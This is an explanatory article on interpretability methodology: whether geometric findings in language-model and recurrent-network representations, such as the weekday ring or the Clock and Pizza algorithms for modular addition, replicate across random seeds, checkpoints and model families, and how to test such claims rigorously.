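# Replicating geometric findings about neural network representations across random seeds, checkpoints and model families

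## What a geometric finding is, and what it means for one to recur

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the activations for a set of related words correspond to a group of points. A geometric finding is a claim that such points form a particular shape, for example that the points for the seven days of the week lie on a circle. The finding recurs if the same shape appears in another network, which may be the same model trained again from scratch, an earlier saved copy of it, or a different model. Recurrence matters in practice because a team that builds a monitoring or steering tool around a shape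 in one model will want to reuse the tool on the next.

The best-known case is the weekday ring. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, and the larger Mistral 7B represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle. In Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, moving an activation to a different point on the circle changed the model's answers to questions about days.

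In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with several circles that repeat at different intervals. They argued that models add two numbers by turning these circles like the hands of a clock.

The oldest of the three is the world map in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a formula that predicts latitude and longitude from a model's activations for place names. The plotted predictions form a recognisable map, and they took this as evidence that the models had learned something more coherent than a collection of word statistics.

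### Where the points come from

All three findings concern the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one running list of numbers for each token, and this list is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call by that name. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both parts read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and both write to it by adding their output back in. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

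$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $h$ is the stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Since layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, and a circle can persist through many layers in a row. It also follows that a geometric finding needs an address. "The model has a weekday circle" is incomplete until someone names the layer and the token.

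The axes of this space have no meaning of their own, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. This is why we can't compare two models coordinate by coordinate.

### How analysts see a shape, and how they test it

We can't see 4,096 dimensions directly, so every reported shape comes through some tool. The most common is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting two of these components gives a flat picture of the points, and the analyst chooses which two. The weekday ring usually shows best in the second and third components because the first tracks a kind of overall intensity.

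A linear probe starts from the answer. The analyst collects activations $A$ for many items, along with a known property $Y$ of each (say, latitude), and finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the formula less likely to overfit its examples. The usual score is $R^2$, one minus the ratio of the formula's squared error to the squared error of guessing the average every time. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one about 0, but only the score on items held out of the fitting is much evidence of a probe's quality. Gurnee and Tegmark warned in their own paper that a high score shows that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it.

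A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of directions used. One direction cannot represent a circle, so the autoencoder tends to use a cluster of similar directions for it. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions by similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the results. They found the weekday ring this way, without labelling which tokens were weekdays for the autoencoder.

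These tools are only observational. To find out whether a shape affects the model's behaviour, researchers intervene on it, most often by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Finally, they run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts; if nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists zeros,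 an average over many prompts, and the activation from a noisy version of the input as possible replacements.

For a geometric claim the useful version swaps only a flat slice of the space, such as the plane that holds the circle. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the slice, the new activation is

$$h = h_o + R(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o),$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from the other one. Everything outside the slice stays as it was. Steering is the looser relative of this: the analyst pushes the activation along a chosen direction or curve and watches the output, with no second prompt at all.

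### What differs between two networks

The smallest change is the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small models from the openly documented Pythia family nine more times each, with the same code, settings and data. Only the starting weights and the order of the data changed. Reordering the data also changed where the text was split, because the code shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences. They ran the experiment partly because conclusions from a single run may mislead.

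A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, starting at step 0, before any training. Two checkpoints from the same run share their starting weights and part of their training history, so they are not independent samples.

Models of different sizes in the same family can share training data and a tokenizer but differ in depth and width, so their activation spaces have different dimensions. Models from different families differ in nearly everything, including what counts as a token. GPT-J has a single token for every whole number up to 361, and Llama 3.1 has one for every whole number up to 999, so even "the activation for 500" needs a definition that works in both.

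### Four explanations of a reported shape

An analyst who reports a circle may have fitted noise. The days of the week give only seven points, which is very few for such a large representation space. In a space with six or more dimensions, a linear formula with a constant term can send seven points in general position to any seven targets, including points evenly spaced around a circle in calendar or alphabetical order. Engels and colleagues fitted their circular probe inside the first five principal components to limit this overfitting.

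Searching for a pattern can mislead as much as fitting one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responsive" brain regions using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random so that the network had learned nothing. Several combinations of layer and principal component still correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations.

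Another possibility is that **the method produces the shape**. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives what PCA does to a path of random steps. The position along the $k$-th component at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, so a plot of any two components is a smooth, regular curve. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely, though the walk itself does not oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a similar result for signals that merely change smoothly in time or space. A smooth curve in a PCA plot of an ordered list, such as years or numbers, may therefore mean little more than that neighbouring items resemble each other.

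Probes can also produce structure that the model lacks, a problem Gurnee and Tegmark raised about their own map. A model could have a separate yes-or-no direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. A latitude probe could still multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude, add them up, and place every city at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map, but the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model. As a general check, *Dead Salmons* suggests running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights and measuring how far the trained network beats that baseline rather than chance.

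A third explanation is that **the training text produces the shape in almost any learner**. *Context Staircase* (2026) records which tokens follow each weekday in a corpus of 36 billion tokens and applies PCA directly to those statistics, without a network. The weekdays still form a cycle. PCA plays a part here too, but it cannot supply the calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the loop for months. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the gap between them, and the paper proves that word vectors learned from such counts will form a loop. The learner's task may hardly matter. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a two-layer transformer that only has to recover which words have appeared so far still arranges the months in a circle.

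The world map faces the same challenge. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the map analysis on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it, and recovered a good part of the same coordinates. Llama-2 does considerably better, so the text statistics captured by these vectors don't explain the whole result, but they explain enough of it that recovering a map from a model no longer settles, by itself, the question Gurnee and Tegmark asked.

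Most people who report a shape have the last explanation in mind, that **the network builds it and uses it**. Establishing this takes an intervention, which may show that the model doesn't use the shape as expected. GPT-2 has the weekday ring and fails almost completely at weekday arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B has the circles and can do the arithmetic, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it doesn't get its answers by going around them. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they patched the activations from the plain sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, with accuracy comparable to its normal performance on such questions. This need not contradict the earlier interventions on the circle, since the model may well use the circle to identify which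 month the question names and do the addition elsewhere.

A shape can have a causal effect even if parts of it have no meaning. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that weekday activations cluster at seven points. They found no sign that the stretches between these points represent times between days, although a steering tool that moves activations along the ring assumes that they do.

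These explanations overlap. The text may hand nearly every learner a circle, and some of those learners may then put it to work.

### What recurrence can rule out

A geometric finding that recurs in a second network is less likely to be noise. The seven days of the week can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders (6!/2, since neither the starting day nor the direction matters), so a ring in random order would match the calendar about once in 360 tries, and two unrelated networks would both match about once in 130,000. These odds hold only if the analyst fixes the inputs, the layer and the rule for choosing the plane before looking at the second network. An analyst who searches hundreds of planes until a ring appears in one network can find a ring in the second the same way. Retraining also changes only some of the accidents that could produce the result. Any quirks of the prompts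 remain if the same prompts are reused, and an earlier checkpoint of the same run shares any chance effects of the starting weights.

Recurrence alone can't distinguish between the other explanations, because all of them predict it. PCA can produce wave patterns of its own, so an analyst who runs it on every model may find them each time. Different developers train on text that relates Monday to Tuesday in much the same way. And if a circle is a good way to represent the calendar, many networks may learn one. A ring that appeared in fifty seeds and ten model families would be very unlikely to be a fluke, but its origin would be about as uncertain as before.

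Explaining why a geometric finding recurs takes further comparisons. A network with random weights can show whether the method produces the pattern, raw counts or static embeddings can show whether the text does, and an intervention repeated in each model can show whether the models use it. Researchers also need to specify which property recurred. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on identical text. Both networks' number vectors had a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and it was stronger in the LSTM. A linear probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors, but did no better than guessing on the LSTM's. Someone who checked only for the repeating pattern would have reported a successful replication and missed this difference.

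## Deciding what has to be the same

Suppose an analyst knows that one model represents the days of the week as a ring and looks for the same ring in a second model. The seven points there are in calendar order, but they form an open horseshoe, and moving an activation along it doesn't change any of the model's answers. Whether the ring recurred depends on which properties had to be the same. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, complain that researchers rarely specify what they mean when they call two networks' structures "similar", or at what level of abstraction they are comparing them.

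### Five levels of sameness

A claim can require any of five things to match. They run roughly from weak to strong, but they don't form a neat ladder.

The least demanding criterion is order. The replicator projects the points onto the chosen plane and reads off the days by angle. The second model passes if the days appear in calendar order, starting from any day and running in either direction. Spacing doesn't matter, so six of the days could crowd into one corner. For a longer list, such as years, a sensible rule is to require a minimum rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree.

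Topology describes only the pieces and holes in a shape, regardless of order or distance. Betti numbers count these features. $\beta_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $\beta_1$ the number of loops, and $\beta_2$ the number of hollow spaces closed off by a surface. A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0) and a filled disc has (1, 0, 0). A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has (1, 2, 1), where the two loops go round the ring and round the tube.

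Seven separate points contain no loops, so analysts use persistent homology to check whether the points form a ring. They grow a ball around every point and note the radius at which each loop appears and the radius at which it fills in. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls meet at a radius of about 0.43, which makes a loop, and the hole in the middle closes at 1. A model passes if exactly one loop lasts much longer than any other, by a factor that the analyst fixes beforehand. A claim about weekdays needs both this test and the one for order, because a wide-open horseshoe fails this test even with its days in order, while a ring of days in alphabetical order passes it.

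The next criterion is that pairwise distances match, apart from one overall scale factor. For the seven days of the week, there are 21 such distances. Equivalently, a rotation or reflection, plus a resizing, must align the two sets of points to within a stated limit. A ring squashed into an ellipse keeps its order and topology but fails this test. The comparison allows any rotation because the axes are arbitrary. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), feature directions from two seeds disagreed as raw coordinates but matched after a rotation aligned them. Some comparisons allow any linear map, which is far more lenient because a linear map can turn an ellipse into a circle. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that measures which preserve geometry distinguished known model families more reliably than these flexible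 ones.

To test for linear readability, the analyst fits a new linear probe in the second model and checks whether it predicts the property well enough on held-out examples. The shape doesn't have to match. Latitude can be readable from a cloud of cities that looks nothing like a map, as long as some direction tracks it. A model can also have the expected shape without the property being readable. The LSTM of Fu and colleagues, for example, has the repeating pattern, but a linear probe can't read the last digits. If the distances matched exactly, a property readable in one model would be readable in the other, because, as *Use and usability* (2026) explains, pairwise distances are enough to predict how well a linear formula can separate any two groups of the items. But real matches are approximate, and the property may depend on a direction along which the items vary so little that losing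 it would hardly change the mismatch score.

The last level is causal use, which *Use and usability* separates from readability because no probe can establish it. Two models pass if the same intervention changes both models' answers as the claim predicts. If the analyst replaces Monday's position on the ring with Wednesday's, answers about "two days later" should shift by two days, and do so more often than after an equally large swap in an unrelated plane. GPT-2 fails at weekday arithmetic, so this task can't test whether it uses the ring.

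*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. Two models share an interpretation if one explicit program is a causal abstraction of both, meaning changing a variable in the program has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of either network.

This mismatch between levels also occurs outside the weekday example. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. Networks that must tolerate random noise in their weights have much less freedom, and their representations end up specific to the task. So trained networks may share a geometry because it is robust, rather than because the task requires it.

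### A population of recurrent networks

The largest early test of sameness at two levels at once came from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks on laboratory tasks and compare them with brain recordings. A recurrent network reads its input one time step at a time and updates a state vector, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked how much a network's internal workings depend on the task and how much on the engineer's choices. They trained networks in 96 configurations, combining four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear function each unit applies), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 seeds per configuration, that came to 2,880 networks per task.

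There were three tasks. In the flip-flop task, pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random on three channels, and the network must keep reporting the most recent pulse on each. In the second, the network turns a constant input into a sine wave whose frequency depends on the input's value. In the third, it receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must add up only the signal the cue indicates.

The team compared geometry using SVCCA, a similarity score computed by keeping the main principal components of each network's activity, finding the linear combinations of each that correlate most strongly across the two networks, and averaging the correlations. To compare dynamics, they searched for fixed points, states that the network stays in or leaves only very slowly while the input is constant. A network trained on the flip-flop task has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered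 signs, roughly at the corners of a cube. The state moves from corner to corner by way of unstable points between them. The team started each network near each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and built a graph of the fixed points and the transition probabilities between them. They then measured the distance between the networks' graphs.

SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function on every task, but the fixed-point graphs of the flip-flop networks were nearly all alike. Each sine-wave network had one fixed point per input frequency, in the middle of the oscillation, with no systematic difference between designs. SVCCA similarity did not always reflect function. On the integration task, a trained and an untrained network sometimes correlated more strongly than two trained networks with different activation functions.

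This is good evidence that a comparison can fail on distances and pass at a more abstract level, with two reservations. On the integration task the fixed-point structure did cluster by activation function. The method also needs equal numbers of fixed points, so the team discarded flip-flop networks with an unusual number, which were under 10% of the population. Those are exactly the networks most likely to have a different topology. (The "topology" here is that of a graph of movements between states, which is closer to causal use than to Betti numbers. Two studies can both report "the same topology" and mean quite different things.)

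In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks that involve timing or comparing two pulses across a delay. They found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings. To remember the size of the first pulse, some networks settled into a nearly motionless state and others kept circling in a loop. Both kinds performed well on the training range, but when the researchers tested delays and pulses larger than any in training, the circling showed up in the output. Turner and colleagues called their results "superficially opposite" to those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, and attributed the difference to the choice of tasks and to their use of unfamiliar inputs.

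A single change can also make networks more similar at one level and less similar at another. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) found across 3,400 recurrent networks that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*).

Even a finding that replicates across thousands of networks may reflect training more than the task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks on context-dependent integration, and all of them learned the familiar solution, which uses fixed points to store the running total. Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for activity from which a linear map could reconstruct an ordinary network's activity. The new networks still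 learned the task, but without storing the total in fixed points. On the flip-flop task, a penalised network had no stable points at the corners, and its output was only slightly worse. The fixed points recur because ordinary training tends to produce them, even though the task can be solved without them. On the integration task, a linear probe could read the context cue from the ordinary networks with high accuracy, whereas the first penalised network needed a nonlinear probe.

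### Clocks and pizzas

The dispute over modular addition is sharper because researchers can write down the candidate algorithms in full. The task is to compute $a + b$ and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$, usually a prime such as 59. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols and learns a vector, or embedding, for each. It scores every possible answer $c$, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

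Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and found what others later named the Clock algorithm. An ordinary clock face, with $p = 12$, shows how it works for a sum such as 8 + 6.

1. Each number becomes a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ with $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. With $k = 1$, each hour is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°.
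2. The network adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, using $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$ and the matching rule for sines. The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°.
3. It scores each candidate by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The candidate 2, at 60°, scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part. Attention can do it, because attention multiplies quantities that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer whose attention was fixed and uniform, so that attention could only add the two embeddings. The network still learned the task perfectly, using a method they named the Pizza algorithm.

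This method also starts with points on a circle, but it then takes their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. For 8 and 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. The pairs 0 + 2 and 9 + 5 also have the answer 2, and their midpoints fall on the same straight line through the centre, on one side of the centre or the other. Each possible answer has its own line, and the region nearest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. The network has to identify the line and ignore the side, which it can do with absolute values. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, combining absolute values roughly doubles the angle. For a midpoint $(x, y)$, a simple version of the circuit computes $|x| - |y|$ and $(|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt{2}$, which here gives (0.32, 0.61). That point lies at 63°, and the nearest hour is 2. Real networks use a more complicated sum of the same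 kind.

The two methods leave different marks on the scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 both have their midpoint at the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish them. With a prime $p$ no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with different $k$. When Zhong and colleagues cut their Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the Clock network kept 100% with its first three.

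They turned this into a test called distance irrelevance, which measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. A second test, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The result was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network.

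They then blended the two designs using an "attention rate", where 0 gives uniform attention, 1 gives ordinary learned attention, and values between mix the two. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as the rate rose. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks. The team's explanation was that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. So two networks can have the same circle of embeddings but use it differently, and someone who compared only the embeddings would report a perfect replication on order, topology and distances.

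Even whether a network counts as circular depends on the threshold. Zhong and colleagues called a network circular if its first four principal components were almost pure waves, with a score of at least 99.5%. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met that threshold, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, although every network counted had perfect validation accuracy. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a tangled three-dimensional curve. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a two-dimensional circle as a robust regularity of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues in support. The strict threshold may explain part of this discrepancy, since a network with a clean circle in its first two components would fail if the next two were not also almost pure waves.

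### The case for one shared algorithm

In two 2025 papers, overlapping teams replied that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they look. McCracken and colleagues started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first fact narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

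McCracken and colleagues argued that networks do something similar with waves. A neuron that follows a wave of one frequency is active for some possible answers and inactive for the rest. If the frequency divides $p$, those answers can be an exact remainder class like the lists above. A prime $p$ has no such classes, so the neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together once the circle is reordered to suit that frequency. When several frequencies are added up, the correct answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores well on all of them. They proved that the number of random frequencies needed to put the correct answer clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and the number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed logarithmic curves. In multilayer perceptrons of up to four layers, they could replace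 every neuron with a fitted sum of waves and keep perfect accuracy. Transformers needed an extra type of wave after the first layer.

The follow-up went after the shapes directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, assumed that the input to each first-layer neuron has the form

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R),$$

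where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the positions of the two numbers on the circle and the $\phi$ terms are offsets that the neuron has learned. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on only two quantities, $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$. The points for all pairs then fill a disc, which is the Pizza's set of midpoints up to a factor of two. If the offsets vary independently, the group needs all four sines and cosines, and the points form a torus. The Clock's circle of summed angles can't appear at this stage under either condition.

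The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found the offsets nearly equal under both uniform and learned attention. They also found the disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They then computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds per model. With either kind of attention, the first layer was mostly a disc, and later layers moved towards a circle, the shape of the answers. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, with no attention, formed a torus and then changed directly to the circle.

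The Betti numbers are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. A disc scores (1, 0, 0), but so does any solid blob, so an analyst gets "disc" whenever the method finds no hole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that persistent homology struggles with small holes, and every disc they checked by hand in the output scores was an artefact of this. The analysis of the offsets supports them better. The gap between uniform and learned attention was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.03 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, compared with at least 0.17 between either of them and the torus networks. On gradient symmetricity, though, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.78 on the same measure, so a difference that Zhong and colleagues had noticed remains.

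The replies show convincingly that most networks taken for Clocks have the first layer of a Pizza. But they defend a weaker form of universality than the one Zhong and colleagues challenged, which was that networks trained on the same task find the same algorithm, in the sense of the same steps. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim instead that networks learn one shape "or linear projections of it". The disc is a projection of the torus, but it loses information, because it puts 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 on the same point while the torus keeps them apart. The two shapes also have different Betti numbers and different distances between points, so they count as the same only under a description more abstract than any of these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this kind of agreement weak universality, meaning the same algorithm or pattern in different internal representations, and reserves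 strong universality for representations that themselves converge. For modular addition, there is now decent evidence for weak universality and good evidence against strong universality.

The weaker claim is still testable, and it fails for one-layer networks that receive the numbers as raw symbols, without learned embeddings. These networks use about $p/2$ frequencies, far more than a logarithmic count. But the weaker claim gives less reason to expect that a tool built on one network will work on another. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and found a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every seed, yet the full tables of scores from two seeds correlated at only 0.446. It is also unclear how to classify these networks. The cut-off that Zhong and colleagues proposed would make them Clocks, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high distance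 irrelevance in their torus networks.

### Writing the claim down first

An analyst who picks the level of description after seeing the new runs can nearly always find one at which they agree. *Position* (2026) recommends describing mechanisms at whatever level stays constant across runs, since the particular neurons involved often change. That is good advice for building a theory, but the level must then be tested on runs that weren't used to choose it. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), another study of modular addition, separated choosing from testing in this way. It used four pairs of development runs to choose which stretch of training to examine, fixed that choice, and then tested it on 20 new pairs.

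A claim about a shape can follow a fixed form:

> At [layer and token], the average activations for [items] over [prompts], in [the plane, and the rule for choosing it], have [property]. A run passes if [measure] reaches [mark] and [a named rival explanation] does not. The claim holds if at least [k] of [n] new runs pass. Runs that the method cannot score count as failures.

For the weekday ring in one of the small Pythia models and its nine retrained copies, this might become:

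> For each day of the week, the layer 6 activation at the weekday token is averaged over 50 fixed sentences. In the second and third principal components, the seven averages lie in calendar order around a single loop. A run passes if the order is exact, the longest-lasting loop survives at least three times as long as the next, and the same network with random weights fails at least one of these two tests. The claim holds if at least eight of the nine new runs pass. It does not cover the parts of the loop between days, or whether the model uses the loop.

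The pass mark for a replication should take into account how well the rival explanation fits, because more than one explanation can score highly. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in their Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found a similar overlap in artificial data, where the basic patterns of either algorithm accounted for 81% of the other's output. With a pass mark of 70%, an analyst would have confirmed whichever algorithm they tried first.

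## Choosing the runs to compare

The weekday claim in the last section needed to pass in eight of nine new runs. How much that would prove depends on how the new runs differ from the original. Nine retrained copies of a small Pythia model start from different weights, so a ring that appears in all of them doesn't depend on one set of starting weights. But the copies share their training text, tokenizer and design, and the ring could still depend on any of those.

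### What "seed" can mean

A result reported "across five seeds" often comes from fewer than five trained models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, a model of the same size that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. They checked their measures of overall geometry on five seeds, but each seed only drew a different sample of about 500,000 tokens to run through the same two models. The measures typically varied by about half a percent or less. This strongly suggests that the text sample was large enough, but a Pythia-1.4B trained from a different seed might still have a different geometry.

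In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) used "seed" in yet another sense. They looked for directions in activation space that track changes of meaning, and repeated the fit five times for each of seven models. The seeds changed the random steps of the fitting, but all five fits started from the same principal components. Ahtesham and Zhong say they did this to isolate the randomness of the optimisation. Matched directions from different fits had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the model (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular). Their similarity to the starting point was only about 0.3, so the fits had moved a long way and still ended up near each other. However, a shared start can lead all five fits to the same one of several possible answers, and finding the others would require fits from different starts.

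The table separates the comparisons that researchers report under this one word from the ones that go beyond it.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Starting weights, data order | Training data, size, architecture, tokenizer |
| Retraining, new weights only | Starting weights | Data order and everything else |
| Retraining, new order only | Data order | Starting weights and everything else |
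| Branched runs | Data order after the branch | Starting weights and all training before the branch |
| New training data | The text, and so its order | Size, architecture, usually the tokenizer |
| New size, same family | Width, depth, starting weights | Training data, tokenizer, often data order |
| New architecture | Design, starting weights | Training data and tokenizer, if the analyst picks a matched pair |
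| New family | Nearly everything | Much of the web text, and sometimes the tokenizer |
| New tool seed | Random choices in fitting an SAE or probe | The model and its activations |
| New text sample | The input sentences | The model, and usually the tool |

Training runs with different seeds may still have much in common. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes models that first train on formal derivations, then keep their transformer blocks and learn English with fresh token embeddings. Three seeds gave very similar patterns of similarity between layers. But if all three runs inherited the same blocks, as seems likely from the description, they shared much more than three ordinary retrainings would. The score also compares each model's layers only with one another, so two models could have the same pattern even if their representations had quite different shapes.

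Starting weights alone can affect results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and the differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. If a shape recurs in every full retraining, there is no need to separate the effects of starting weights and data order, but doing so is the obvious next step if the shape is absent from some runs.

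### Public sets of retrained models

Very few researchers can afford to train nine language models to check a geometric finding such as a circle, but they can use PolyPythias, a set of trained models released by van der Wal and colleagues. It adds nine retrained copies of the original Pythia model at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), making 50 runs with the originals. The new runs alone have about 7,000 checkpoints. At 160 million parameters, there are also three runs that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights.

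Van der Wal and colleagues found training largely stable. They fitted probes for seven language tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and recognising names, and the scores followed similar curves in every seed. They describe the representations as similar across seeds, but the scores measure only how well probes can read this information from them. Their one geometric measurement, the angle between probe subspaces, compares successive checkpoints of the same run, so it doesn't show whether the representations have the same geometry in different seeds.

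The models' answers agreed less well than their scores, so two runs can have nearly the same accuracy but get different questions right. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of answers, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science benchmarks, it settled at about 0.5 between seeds. If each question had four equally popular options, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer about 62% of the time.

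Two of the 50 runs, the 410-million-parameter models with seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before the accuracy fell. Suppose the weekday ring is missing from only these two models. If the claim is that this training recipe produces a ring, both runs count against it. If the claim is about models that trained successfully, the analyst may exclude them, but only by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the ring is present.

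In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) dropped any Pythia run whose loss on recent text was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for its size (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This left 42 of the 50 runs, including only six of the ten smallest models. They acknowledge that filtering can reduce the observed variation, which is a good reason to report the count with and without the excluded runs.

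Some older sets of runs are still useful, including the 25 retrained copies of BERT in MultiBERTs and the five public seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. These runs are worth checking for known faults before use. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses only four of the five GPT-2 seeds because one of the medium runs has a documented problem.

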